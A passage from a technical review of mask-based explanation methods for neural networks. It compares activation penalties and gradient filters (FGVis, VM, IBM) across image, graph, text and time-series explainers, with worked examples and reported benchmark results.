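On 3,304 ImageNet photographs, the first-layer version kept an average of 17.7 per cent of the image, compared with 43.3 per cent if it had kept every pixel connected to the selected units. Sahoo and colleagues scored the maps by cropping each photograph to the box around the highlighted pixels and combining the crop's size with the network's confidence in it. Lower scores are better. SMUG's median was −1.26, compared with −1.10 for Grad-CAM and −0.29 for Integrated Gradients on pixels. Without the solver's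 minimisation, the score was almost the same, at −1.23, because it depends on the box and not on which pixels the mask keeps inside it.

They also show that this score is easy to game. In a picture with a large cat and a small copy of it, removing the small cat lowered the network's confidence only from 0.84 to 0.83, while removing the large one lowered it to 0.15. A search for the best-scoring box chose the small cat, while SMUG highlighted the large one. This is only one picture, but it tests the right thing, since both cats are evidence for the category and the prediction on the unaltered picture depended mostly on one of them.

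### The price of a penalty

The first criticism of penalties is that their weights need tuning. Wagner and colleagues argue that guided feature inversion and other methods defend against false evidence in ways that add settings to tune by hand and lower the resolution of the maps. The weights have varied in practice. Du and colleagues raised $\delta$ from 1 to 10 when they moved from ImageNet to PASCAL VOC07, and InputIBA uses a $\beta$ of 10 at the hidden layer and 20 at the pixels.

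The three-input network from earlier shows why the value matters. Its clean activations are (3, 0). Subtracting $\beta$ times the squared distance from the output gives:

| Features kept | Output | Squared distance | Result, $\beta = 0.1$ | Result, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$ | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 4 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
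| $x_3$ | 3 | 10 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 is too weak. Keeping $x_2$ and $x_3$ still beats keeping $x_1$ and $x_3$, even though most of the output then comes through the newly active $h_2$, and keeping $x_3$ alone still beats keeping $x_2$ alone. At 0.5, both rankings reverse. With a much higher weight, the penalty for removing anything from a real photograph would be too large.

The effect of a penalty weight of 0.5 depends on the scale of the network's activations, so the value does not carry over to other networks. Dividing all the first-layer weights by 10 and multiplying the output weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input, but makes the hidden activations ten times smaller and the squared distances a hundred times smaller. A penalty weight of 0.5 then has the effect that 0.005 had before, and the rerouted masks score best again.

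Dividing by $\lVert h \rVert^2$, as in feature inversion, corrects for rescaling when the whole layer shrinks by the same factor, but not when only $h_2$ shrinks. In that case the penalty for activating $h_2$ falls from 1 to 0.01, while the clean norm stays at 3 because $h_2$ is zero on the clean input. A rule that depends only on whether an activation is above or below its clean value is unaffected by such rescaling, and I think this is the better argument for gradient filters.

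Zhang and McMillan gave a different reason in September 2025. They preferred to filter gradients because filtering is lightweight and introduces no additional gradients. The saving in memory is modest. A penalty on all the convolutional layers of VGG-16 has to store about 13.5 million clean activations per image, or 54 megabytes at 32-bit precision. A filter that compares activations with their clean values has to store the same numbers, while one that needs only the on/off states stores one bit per unit.

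Computing time depends more on the rest of the method than on the distance term, because one backward pass can compute the gradients for the score and all the distances together. Guided feature inversion took about 8 seconds per photograph on VGG-19. InputIBA took 24 seconds on VGG-16, and the InputIBA paper lists the extra optimisation and overall complexity as the method's main drawbacks.

Instability is a more plausible worry. The gradient of a squared distance is proportional to the deviation, so it is largest when the mask has removed most of the photograph. EQO starts there, with every mask value at 0, so a penalty strong enough to matter late in the search could overwhelm the category score at the start. InputIBA has a separate difficulty because it trains two components against each other, and its maps change with the number of training steps. None of these papers measures how much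 the maps vary between repeated runs, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The latest version of Zhang and McMillan's paper reports no results for the relevance-weighted penalty from which they derive their filter. Its main comparison of eleven methods omits guided feature inversion, InputIBA and SMUG, so there are no values of ρ for them. The missing experiment would take fairly little work. It would involve keeping EQO as it is, replacing the filter with an explicit penalty at several weights, and comparing the insertion scores and ρ.

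## Matching internal representations in graphs, text and time series

Researchers have run an experiment on graphs much like the one missing for images. They added a penalty on the distance between hidden representations to two existing explainers, left the explainers otherwise unchanged, and measured the effect. Results are also easier to check on graphs and time series than on photographs, where nobody knows which pixels a trained classifier used. Researchers can build graphs or time series in which a known part determines the label, then test whether an explainer finds it.

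Many of these explainers also train a separate network to produce masks, using a large set of inputs, so explaining a new input takes a single pass instead of a new search.

### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network represents each node by a list of numbers, its embedding, which every layer updates using the embeddings of neighbouring nodes. An explainer looks for a small subgraph that is enough for the network to make the same prediction. GNNExplainer searches for a new mask, which marks the parts to keep, for each graph, while PGExplainer trains a second network to choose the edges.

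Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, give an example of how little the prediction alone constrains this search. Their network classifies the sentiment of sentences, using words as nodes and grammatical links as edges. One sentence, labelled positive in the dataset, says that a film won't win any awards but will win hearts. On its first run, GNNExplainer picked out "definitely win some hearts". On its second, it picked out "win academy awards", from the clause that says the film won't.

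Zhao and colleagues distinguish two causes of such spurious explanations. The subgraph may be unlike anything in the training data (a molecule with missing bonds may not be a possible molecule), which makes the network's output unreliable. Or the network may reach the same label from different internal features, which is pathway rerouting under another name. Their remedy is to add a penalty to the explainer's usual objective:

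$$\min_{G'} \; H\big(\hat{y}, f(G')\big) + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{v} \lVert h_v^{\ell} - \tilde{h}_v^{\ell} \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the original prediction $\hat{y}$ and the prediction on the subgraph $G'$. The second compares the embedding of each node $v$ at each layer $\ell$ in the full graph and in the subgraph. When a layer merges nodes, this term compares average embeddings instead. A separate constraint limits the subgraph's size.

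Removing part of a graph is bound to change some embeddings, and a plain distance counts every dimension equally. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, therefore compare it with three alternatives:

- Anchors. A clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings from many graphs into about 20 groups. The loss compares how far the two embeddings are from each group's centre.
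- Gaussian mixture. The same centres serve as the peaks of bell curves, and the loss compares the probabilities that the two embeddings belong to each group. Distant centres then have little influence.
- Mutual information. A small network learns to recognise embeddings of the same node after random units have been dropped, and its judgement of similarity replaces the distance.

The anchor and Gaussian losses constrain the embedding less than the plain distance does. Suppose two anchors are at (0, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0), and the embedding changes from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 1), so that one unit switches off and another switches on. Both embeddings are √5 from each anchor, so both losses are zero, while the squared distance between the embeddings is 2. The same could happen in the tested networks, because 20 centres span at most 19 of the 64 dimensions of a node embedding.

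Four of the datasets have known answers. BA-Shapes and Tree-Grid contain small shapes attached to a larger graph, and the edges of the shape are the correct explanation for its nodes. In Infection, the label depends on the shortest path to an infected node. Mutag contains 4,337 molecules, with two chemical groups, NH₂ and NO₂, as the correct explanation. The scores below are AUROC percentages, the chance that the explainer ranks a correct edge above an incorrect one:

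| Explainer and added loss | BA-Shapes | Tree-Grid | Infection | Mutag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 93.1 | 86.2 | 92.2 | 74.9 |
| + plain distance | 95.3 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 76.3 |
| + anchors | 97.1 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 78.9 |
| + mutual information | 97.4 | 92.2 | 93.2 | 78.2 |
| + Gaussian mixture | 96.7 | 92.5 | 93.1 | 79.3 |
| PGExplainer | 96.9 | 92.7 | 89.6 | 83.7 |
| + plain distance | 97.2 | 95.8 | 90.5 | 92.8 |
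| + anchors | 98.7 | 94.7 | 91.6 | 94.5 |
| + mutual information | 99.3 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 94.3 |
| + Gaussian mixture | 99.2 | 96.4 | 92.5 | 95.9 |

Every added loss improved both explainers on all four datasets, although GNNExplainer's gains on Infection were about the size of the variation between runs. The largest gain was 12.2 points, for PGExplainer on Mutag, where the plain distance alone gained 9.1. The Gaussian loss is looser than the plain distance but performed better in all eight comparisons.

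Zhao and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ separately for each dataset and tested on all instances, so the reported gains may be somewhat inflated. With PGExplainer, accuracy rose and then fell as they increased $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 1,000. A penalty that is too strong interferes with preserving the prediction, as we would expect from the three-input network.

Explanations also became more repeatable. Over five runs on Tree-Grid, the average difference between GNNExplainer's sets of six top-ranked edges fell from 4.39 to 2.13 with the Gaussian loss, and PGExplainer's fell from 1.38 to 0.13. On Mutag, GNNExplainer improved less, from 4.78 to 3.85. Repeatability is useful but is weak evidence of accuracy by itself, since an explainer could choose the same wrong edges every time.

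The theoretical argument for the penalty is weaker than the experiments. Zhao and colleagues propose maximising the information that the graph $G$, the subgraph $G'$ and the prediction $\hat{Y}$ all share, which they expand as

$$I(G', \hat{Y}) + I(G, G') + H(G' \mid G, \hat{Y}) - H(G').$$

They then drop the two entropy terms, which leaves the usual objective plus an alignment term, $I(G, G')$. But the network computes $\hat{Y}$ from $G$ alone, so $\hat{Y}$ adds no information once $G$ is known, and $H(G' \mid G, \hat{Y})$ equals $H(G' \mid G)$. The two dropped terms therefore sum to $-I(G, G')$. If we keep them, they cancel the alignment term and only the usual objective remains. The penalty may still be a good idea, but this derivation does not justify it.

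### Text

In rationalization, a selector network chooses words from a text, and a classifier predicts the label from only those words, called the rationale. The rationale is therefore certain to be what the classifier used. Researchers usually train the two networks together.

Joint training creates a different problem, because the classifier can adapt to whatever the selector does. If the selector kept a comma in every positive review and a full stop in every negative one, the classifier could learn this code and predict perfectly, but the rationales would be useless to a reader.

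Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, add two losses that make the classifier process rationales more like full texts. For output matching, they first train a teacher classifier on full texts, then train the main classifier to give similar probabilities when it receives only the rationale. For feature matching, they run the main classifier on both versions of each text in a batch and compare the features that come out of a late layer:

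$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feature}} = \lVert E_x - E_z \rVert + \sum_{k=2}^{5} \lVert C_k^x - C_k^z \rVert.$$

$E_x$ and $E_z$ are the average features of the full texts and the rationales. Each $C_k$ is a higher moment, which describes how the features spread around their average.

This constraint is much weaker than activation preservation because it compares whole batches. Suppose one feature is 0.9 for a positive review and 0.1 for a negative one, and their rationales give 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. The averages and all higher moments match, so the loss is zero even though the two reviews' values have been swapped. The output loss limits such swaps because it compares predictions one review at a time.

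Huang and colleagues also apply both matching losses only to the classifier, so the selector receives no gradient from them and benefits only by training with a better classifier. The classifier learns to produce suitable features from the mask it is given, whereas activation preservation fixes the model and adapts the mask to it. The resulting rationale explains the newly trained classifier and may not explain the teacher.

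The tests use beer and hotel reviews in which people have marked the words relevant to each aspect, such as a beer's aroma. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of selected words that are correct with the share of correct words that are selected. They are for beer rationales of about 16 per cent of the text:

| Matching losses | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and outputs | 67.5 | 53.4 | 51.4 |
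| Outputs only | 64.0 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| Neither | 59.4 | 36.8 | 42.7 |

Feature matching raised F1 by 0.6 to 8.9 points for all three aspects at all four rationale lengths. Huang and colleagues built their method on the rationalization method CAR, and their complete method also outperformed CAR by 1.4 to 2.5 points on all three aspects of the hotel reviews.

Unlike the planted shapes in a graph, these human annotations show which words a person considers relevant, but a classifier could predict the aroma rating from other words. The result is therefore good evidence that feature matching produces rationales that make more sense to readers, but little evidence about rerouting.

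Attributing a language model's output to its prompt is closer to the graph problem, because the model is already trained and should stay fixed. A matching loss would therefore have to update only the mask over the prompt's words. A natural choice is to compare the hidden states at the last position, from which the model predicts the next word. Comparing them at every remaining word would be stricter, but it would penalise removing any word that affects the hidden states of later words, even if it doesn't affect the answer. Deleting words also shifts the positions of later words, so hidden states could change even if the deleted words were irrelevant.

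### Time series

TimeX, an explainer for time-series classifiers, matches the relations between examples instead of the representations themselves. Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, designed it to avoid running the original classifier on masked inputs, which may be unlike anything it was trained on. It works as follows:

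1. A mask network assigns each time step of each sensor a probability of being kept, and the program turns these into a mask of zeros and ones.
2. Random values with the typical mean and spread for that time step and sensor replace the removed ones. (Where the classifier's architecture allows, the program blocks attention to the removed steps instead.)
3. A copy of the original encoder, the part of the classifier that produces embeddings, processes the masked series. Training adjusts the copy's weights along with the mask network.
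4. The loss compares the copy with the original, which still receives the full series.

For a batch of $N$ series, the part of the loss that matches representations is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{relations}} = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i,j} \big( \cos(z_i, z_j) - \cos(z_i^E, z_j^E) \big)^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the original's embedding of series $i$ and $z_i^E$ is the copy's embedding of the masked version. If two heartbeats have a similarity of 0.9 in the original and 0.4 in the copy, the pair contributes 0.25 before averaging. A second loss does the same for outputs, comparing how much the predictions for two series differ in the original and in the copy. Further terms keep the mask small and its kept steps connected.

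Queen and colleagues chose to match relations between embeddings because they think matching the embeddings directly would stop the copy from learning useful features of masked series. But if the copy swapped the roles of two hidden units in every embedding, no cosine similarity would change. The loss therefore doesn't show whether the evidence runs through the same units as before, and even a perfect match would describe the retrained copy, not the original classifier.

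They tested the parts of the loss on electrocardiograms (ECGs), using three kinds of heartbeat. The correct explanation is the QRS interval, the sharp spike in each beat, which cardiologists use to recognise the two abnormal kinds. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds:

| Matching losses in TimeX | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations and outputs | 0.472 | 0.566 | 0.446 |
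| Outputs only | 0.370 | 0.330 | 0.508 |
| Relations only | 0.162 | 0.135 | 0.550 |
| Contrastive alignment in place of relations | 0.477 | 0.490 | 0.478 |

Adding relation matching to output matching raised AUPRC by 0.102, but relation matching alone did badly. The contrastive version, which aligns the two sets of embeddings with a standard technique called SimCLR, had about the same AUPRC as the full method but lower precision. Some form of representation matching helps here, but the choice between matching relations and aligning embeddings matters less.

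TimeX++ drops the copy and the matching of representations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TimeX++*, object that TimeX needs access to the classifier's weights, and that the retrained copy could learn to read the label from a signal in the masked series. This is the same danger as the comma and full stop code. TimeX++ instead uses a generator that turns the mask and the original series into a new, realistic series, and runs the unchanged classifier on that:

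$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} + \beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{distribution}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reference}}).$$

The output term keeps the prediction close to the original. The last two terms keep the generated series close to the distribution of real data and to an ordinary masked version with random fill. These terms constrain only the inputs and outputs, so the hidden activations can still change.

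On the ECG data, AUPRC rose from 0.472 to 0.660. It was 0.642 without the distribution term and fell to 0.152 without the reference term. This drop makes sense because the generator receives the whole original series. If nothing ties its output to the mask, it can reproduce the series and keep the prediction whatever the mask selects. Even with the reference term, the generator might include some evidence from the removed parts in its output.

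*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends TimeX++ to counterfactuals, which are altered series that receive a different label, and restricts the alterations to the region selected by the mask. Its constraints again apply to the input. *TimeSAE* (2026) reports explanations closer to the original data distribution than those of TimeX and TimeX++, including when the data come from a different source. *NVExplain* (2026) uses internal representations instead, scoring the 128 most recent time steps with embeddings from the forecasting model MOMENT.

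### What a known answer can test

The synthetic time series used to test TimeX and TimeX++ are built so that the correct explanations are known. In FreqShapes, for example, Queen and colleagues insert upward or downward spikes every 10 or 17 steps. The direction and spacing of the spikes determine the class, and their positions are the correct explanation. On this dataset, the AUPRC was 0.832 for TimeX, 0.891 for TimeX++ and 0.752 for Integrated Gradients.

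Agreement with the planted answer is stronger evidence than an insertion score because a mask can't achieve it by producing a high probability through unusual hidden activity. But the planted answer describes the task, and the classifier may solve the task differently. Two neighbouring spikes are enough to determine both the direction and the spacing, so a classifier could ignore the others, and a faithful map that left them out would score lower against the planted answer.

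When Liu and colleagues removed the output term in one TimeX++ ablation, AUPRC on the ECG data fell only from 0.660 to 0.621, still far above TimeX. No other term in the objective, as they write it, involves the classifier. A method can apparently find most of the QRS interval from the regularities of heartbeats, without using the model it is meant to explain.

A better test is to change the model and check whether the explanation changes with it. Zhao and colleagues did this with MixMotif, a set of graphs in which a cycle, house or grid is attached to a base, which is a tree, ladder or wheel. The label is the attached shape. Every combination is equally likely in the unbiased version, but in the biased version each shape is attached to one particular base 80 per cent of the time, so a network can predict the label from the base instead of the shape.

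The network trained on unbiased graphs classified 98.2 per cent of unbiased test graphs correctly. The one trained on biased graphs managed only 76.5 per cent, which confirms that it had come to rely partly on the base. These are the AUROC scores for highlighting the attached shape:

| Explainer | Network trained without bias | Network trained with bias |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.711 | 0.748 |
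| PGExplainer with alignment | 0.795 | 0.266 |

Without alignment, PGExplainer highlighted the attached shape about equally for both networks and so missed the shortcut. With alignment, it highlighted the shape for the unbiased network and mostly the base for the biased one. The score for the unbiased network rose with alignment. It should have fallen if alignment simply favoured the base, which could happen because the embedding of the whole graph is easier to preserve when more of the graph remains.

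I find this the most convincing result for representation matching in any of these data types, but we can't tell from it whether 0.266 is the right score. A network that used only the base would classify about a third of the unbiased graphs correctly, so one that reaches 76.5 per cent must still use the attached shape a good deal.

*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) removes this uncertainty by setting a network's weights by hand. The paper presents 14 graph networks, each of which detects one chemical pattern by a known rule, and these made no errors on millions of real molecules. If an explainer highlights the wrong atoms, the cause can't be a shortcut the network learned.

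GNNExplainer and PGExplainer did no better than chance on most of the patterns. Integrated Gradients did much better, but its success depended on the formula the network used in its final step to combine the atoms' activations. With one formula, it ranked the correct atoms first in every molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns, but with another that detects the same patterns, it did so for only one.

Matuszek and colleagues caution that the same failures may not occur in other architectures. They did not test the alignment losses, which would be easy to add to both explainers that failed. Testing them would show whether alignment helps when the correct explanation is certain, though a small hand-built network may have fewer spare hidden features for rerouting than a trained one.

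## Filtering the gradients that push activations away

A gradient filter edits the backward pass and leaves the search objective unchanged, whereas a penalty adds a term to the objective. At each hidden unit, the program compares the masked activation with the clean one and sets the unit's gradient to zero if a fixed rule forbids the change. The forward pass stays the same, so the search still uses the unmodified network's score.

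The gradient $\gamma_j$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the masked activation $\tilde{h}_j$ of unit $j$. The search lowers the loss, so a negative $\gamma_j$ pushes the activation up and a positive one pushes it down.

### Keeping each unit between zero and its clean value

Wagner and colleagues built FGVis on a simple condition: a masked photograph may activate a unit only if the full photograph activated it too. If units detect features at particular positions, the masked photograph can then contain only features that the original has in the same place. In a ReLU network, the condition for every unit is

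$$0 \le \tilde{h}_j \le h_j.$$

Other activation functions can give negative values, and a unit with a negative clean value must stay between that value and zero. The condition covers every layer with a nonlinearity except the final classification layer.

There are more direct ways to enforce this. Wagner and colleagues rejected a penalty because it adds a weight to tune. They also rejected a clamp in the forward pass, which would replace each activation with

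$$\bar{h}_j = \min\big(h_j, \max(0, \tilde{h}_j)\big).$$

A clamp would guarantee that activations stay within the limits, but it would change the model under study. The three-input network from earlier has clean activations of (3, 0), so a clamp would hold $h_2$ at 0. Keeping $x_2$ and $x_3$ would then give an output of 2, while the unclamped network gives 5.

FGVis therefore uses the clamp only in the backward pass. A clamp has a slope of 1 inside its range and 0 outside, which gives the filter

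$$\hat{\gamma}_j = \begin{cases} \gamma_j & \text{if } 0 \le \tilde{h}_j \le h_j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The filter has no parameters to tune. It does not affect a penalty on the mask's area, because that penalty acts on the mask directly and not through the network.

In the same small network, this filtering can move a search away from the rerouted mask. If the current mask keeps $x_2$ and $x_3$, both hidden units are at 1, and while both stay active the output equals $-x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$. Restoring a little of $x_1$ would lower the output, so an ordinary search leaves it out. FGVis zeroes the gradient of $h_2$, which is above its clean value of 0, and keeps the gradient of $h_1$. The gradient for $x_1$ then includes only its contribution to $h_1$, so the search restores $x_1$, which switches $h_2$ off. Because $x_3$ acts only through $h_2$, its gradient is now zero, and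 any penalty on area will remove it.

On real classifiers, this filter is the defence that almost eliminated explanations for absent categories in the experiment described earlier.

### From a matching penalty to ClipGrad

Zhang and McMillan derive their main filter, VM (value matching), from a penalty. They add to the insertion loss the distance of each unit from its clean value, weighted by the unit's relevance:

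$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ins}} + \kappa \sum_j s_j\,|\tilde{h}_j - h_j|, \qquad s_j = |\gamma_j|.$$

Here $\gamma_j$ is the gradient of the insertion loss alone. The derivation treats $s_j$ as a constant when it takes the gradient of the penalty. Away from the clean value, the slope of $|\tilde{h}_j - h_j|$ is +1 if the unit is too high and −1 if it is too low, so the total gradient is

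$$\gamma_j + \kappa\,|\gamma_j|\,\text{sign}(\tilde{h}_j - h_j) = |\gamma_j|\,\big[\text{sign}(\gamma_j) + \kappa\,\text{sign}(\tilde{h}_j - h_j)\big].$$

At $\kappa = 1$ only two outcomes remain. If the insertion loss pushes the unit back towards its clean value, the signs agree and the total is $2\gamma_j$. If it pushes the unit further away, the signs differ and the total is zero. Zhang and McMillan absorb the factor of 2 into the step size, which leaves the VM rule:

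$$\hat{\gamma}_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \gamma_j \le 0 \text{ and } \tilde{h}_j > h_j, \\ 0 & \text{if } \gamma_j > 0 \text{ and } \tilde{h}_j \le h_j, \\ \gamma_j & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The method still has a weight, $\kappa$, which the derivation fixes at 1. Suppose a unit has a clean value of 0, a masked value of 0.5 and a gradient of −0.8. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the total gradient would be −0.4, and the unit would still rise, at half strength. With $\kappa = 2$, the total would be +0.8, and the unit would move back towards 0. With $\kappa = 1$, the total is 0. VM therefore stops the loss from pushing a unit away from its clean value but, unlike an ordinary distance penalty, doesn't pull back a unit that has already moved away.

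Fixing the weight $\kappa$ is more reasonable here than for the penalties discussed earlier, because a $\kappa$ of 1 means the same thing in every network. If a unit's activations become ten times smaller and its outgoing weights ten times larger, its gradient grows tenfold and its distance shrinks tenfold, so their product stays the same.

The derivation covers only a single layer, though. When every layer has a filter, each filter receives gradients that the filters above it have already altered, so the sign it tests may differ from the sign of the true gradient.

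### The one-sided variants

Each half of the VM rule is also a filter by itself. IVM (inactivated value matching) keeps only the case in which a unit is above its clean value and the loss pushes it higher. AVM (activated value matching) keeps only the case in which a unit is at or below its clean value and the loss pushes it lower.

IBM (inactivated binary matching) zeroes the gradient if $\gamma_j \le 0$ and $h_j \le 0$. This blocks increases in units that were inactive on the clean input and leaves all other gradients unchanged, regardless of the size of the clean activation.

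Here are five invented units and the gradient that each filter lets through:

| Unit | Clean | Masked | Loss gradient | FGVis | VM | IVM | AVM | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.4 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
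| E | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Unit A's activation is below its clean value and the loss pushes it back up, so every filter allows the change. Unit B, a typical rerouting unit, is inactive on the photograph but active on the masked version, and only AVM allows its activation to increase.

Unit D is below its clean value, and the loss would reduce it further. VM and AVM prevent this, while the other filters allow it on the reasoning that a mask should be free to remove features. Unit E was active on the clean input and is now too strong. IBM still lets E grow because it checks only whether the unit was active on the clean input.

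C is the odd case because it is above its clean value, yet FGVis stops the loss from bringing it back down. The FGVis filter is derived from a clamp. In a network with a real clamp, C would count as 1.0 whether its raw activation was 1.4 or 1.3, so its gradient would correctly be zero. FGVis uses that zero gradient without the clamp, so the later layers still receive the full 1.4. In a ReLU network, IVM has the same limits as FGVis but allows the activation to come back down. Zhang and McMillan point out this difference between FGVis and VM.

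BM, a two-sided binary version, should only keep active units active and inactive units inactive, but its rule blocks every decrease in a unit that was active on the clean input. It would also block C, although a fall from 1.4 to 1.0 does not switch the unit off. This happens because BM measures an active unit's deviation as $h_j - \tilde{h}_j$, which is not a true distance, since it keeps falling as the unit rises above its clean value. Zhang and McMillan use only the half that concerns inactive units, which gives IBM.

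The filters need to be adapted for networks other than plain ReLU ones. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, Zhang and McMillan place them after all 18 GELU functions, which are similar to ReLU but smooth and can output small negative values. IBM there treats any clean value of zero or below as inactive. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, VM acts on the output of the attention module in each of the 12 blocks. In ResNet-50, the difficulty is that part of the signal bypasses the filtered layers inside each block.

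### Blocked units can still move

A filter zeroes a gradient at a unit, but the search adjusts pixels, and each pixel feeds many units. Suppose one mask value affects units A and B from the table. Raising it by 1 would raise A by 1 and B by 2. Without a filter, the gradient for the mask value is

$$(-0.3)(1) + (-0.8)(2) = -1.9.$$

VM removes B's share of the gradient, leaving −0.3. With a step size of 0.1, the mask value rises by 0.03 instead of 0.19. B still rises from 0.5 to 0.56 because the pixel that strengthens A also strengthens B. The filter therefore slows B's move away from its clean value but doesn't stop it.

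A filter can even move a unit's activation away from its clean value. Suppose the mask value instead affects A and C, again by factors of 1 and 2. The unfiltered gradient is −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1, so the mask value falls by 0.01 and C falls from 1.40 to 1.38, closer to its clean value. FGVis discards C's gradient, so the mask value rises by 0.03 and C rises to 1.46. VM avoids this because it keeps both gradients.

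In every variant, a ReLU unit whose weighted sum is below zero passes no gradient, because a slight change in its input leaves its output at zero. No gradient can therefore push an inactive unit to switch on. It switches on only as a side effect of changes driven by gradients through other units, and a filter can act only after that, by blocking the gradient that would increase the unit's activation.

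The filter also doesn't affect some parts of the search. EQO draws a new reference colour at each step, which changes activations before the mask changes. The area penalty pushes mask values up or down regardless of the hidden units. Zhang and McMillan use the optimiser Adam, which mixes each new gradient with those of earlier steps, so a mask value can keep rising for a while after a filter has removed the gradient that was raising it.

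The December 2025 version of their paper describes VM as strictly enforcing equal activations, which is too strong. At the end of VGG-16's convolutional part, VM's cosine similarity is 0.688, not far above the 0.640 of Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that does nothing to preserve activations. The comparison is slightly unfair to VM because Zhang and McMillan measure activations during the insertion test, which replaces whole pixels in the order given by the finished map, whereas the filter worked on the soft masks used in the search. Even so, filtering at every convolutional layer clearly leaves the network's activations some way from their clean values.

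### The resemblance to guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation also filters gradients at ReLU units, and its sharp, attractive maps turned out to reveal little about the prediction.

Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient through a ReLU unit if the unit is active. Guided backpropagation also requires that raising the unit's activation would raise the category score, and discards the gradient otherwise. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough channels, guided backpropagation produces a map that is approximately the input image, whatever the category.

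The proof is easiest to follow for one small patch $y$ of the image. If channel $i$ has weights $w_i$ and its unit at that patch affects the category score with weight $V_i$, the patch's part of the map is proportional to

$$\sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot y > 0} \max(V_i, 0)\; w_i.$$

The sum includes only channels that respond to the patch. Random weights point in all directions, but those with $w_i \cdot y > 0$ point, on average, in the direction of $y$. The factors $\max(V_i, 0)$ are never negative, so they cannot cancel this average, and the sum is a scaled copy of the patch. Together, these copies reproduce the image. In the ordinary gradient, $V_i$ is negative as often as positive, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. For weights that cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 channels are enough for a fairly accurate copy.

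With a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers the image only partly. In VGG-16, the convolutional layers drop patches without edges or other learned patterns, but they drop much the same patches for every category. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two random categories on each of 10,000 ImageNet images, and guided backpropagation's maps differed far less than ordinary gradient maps. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby" (a tall fur hat). The gradient map changed sharply, but the guided map barely changed. Replacing the trained weights of the dense layers with random ones also made almost no difference to the guided map, although those layers turn the detected features into a category.

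Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the criticism to a family of methods that modify backpropagation. Of the eight they tested, only DeepLIFT gave maps that depended properly on the network's later layers. Several of the others fail because they pass back only positive relevance. Each step back through a layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices pushes every starting vector towards the same direction. The category determines the starting vector, so its influence shrinks as the relevance is passed back to the pixels.

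They also suggest why researchers took so long to notice the problem. Nobody knows what the correct map looks like, and most ImageNet photographs show a single object, so a map that ignores the category still highlights the right object. The same problem could go unnoticed in FEI, which Zhang and McMillan test on ImageNet and on photographs of birds, always for the network's top category.

How close are the filters to guided backpropagation? It depends on whether a unit is above or below its clean value. The table lists the changes in an active unit that each rule lets the search pursue:

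| Rule | At or below its clean value | Above its clean value |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | increases | increases |
| VM | increases | decreases |
| AVM | increases | both |
| IVM | both | decreases |
| FGVis | both | neither |
| IBM | both | both, or only decreases if the clean value was zero |

Zhang and McMillan liken IBM to guided backpropagation, but VM and AVM match it more closely. They apply the same rule as guided backpropagation to any unit at or below its clean value. Many of the photograph's active units are probably in this range while the mask is small, since most of their input is missing. On the clean photograph, VM would give guided backpropagation throughout the convolutional layers, while IBM would give the ordinary gradient. AVM's maps on VGG-16 emphasise edges, which is consistent with the resemblance, although Zhang and McMillan attribute the emphasis to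 increases in activation that build up from layer to layer.

ClipGrad does not filter VGG-16's dense layers, so ordinary gradients carry information about the category as far as the last convolutional layer. This information helps, but perhaps only with the coarse features of the map. Sixt and colleagues examined a similarly divided method that uses a rule equivalent to gradient times input in the dense layers and a modified rule in the convolutional layers. When they randomised the weights of VGG-16, regions of the map became stronger or weaker, but the underlying image structure remained.

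The methods also use the gradients differently. Guided backpropagation makes one backward pass and displays the result. A mask search runs the real network after every update, so its mask must produce a high category score under a limit on area. Wagner and colleagues make a similar point in favour of FGVis. They note that gradient and guided backpropagation maps look most like FGVis maps, which consist mostly of object edges. But an FGVis explanation is itself an image that anyone can give to the network to check the prediction.

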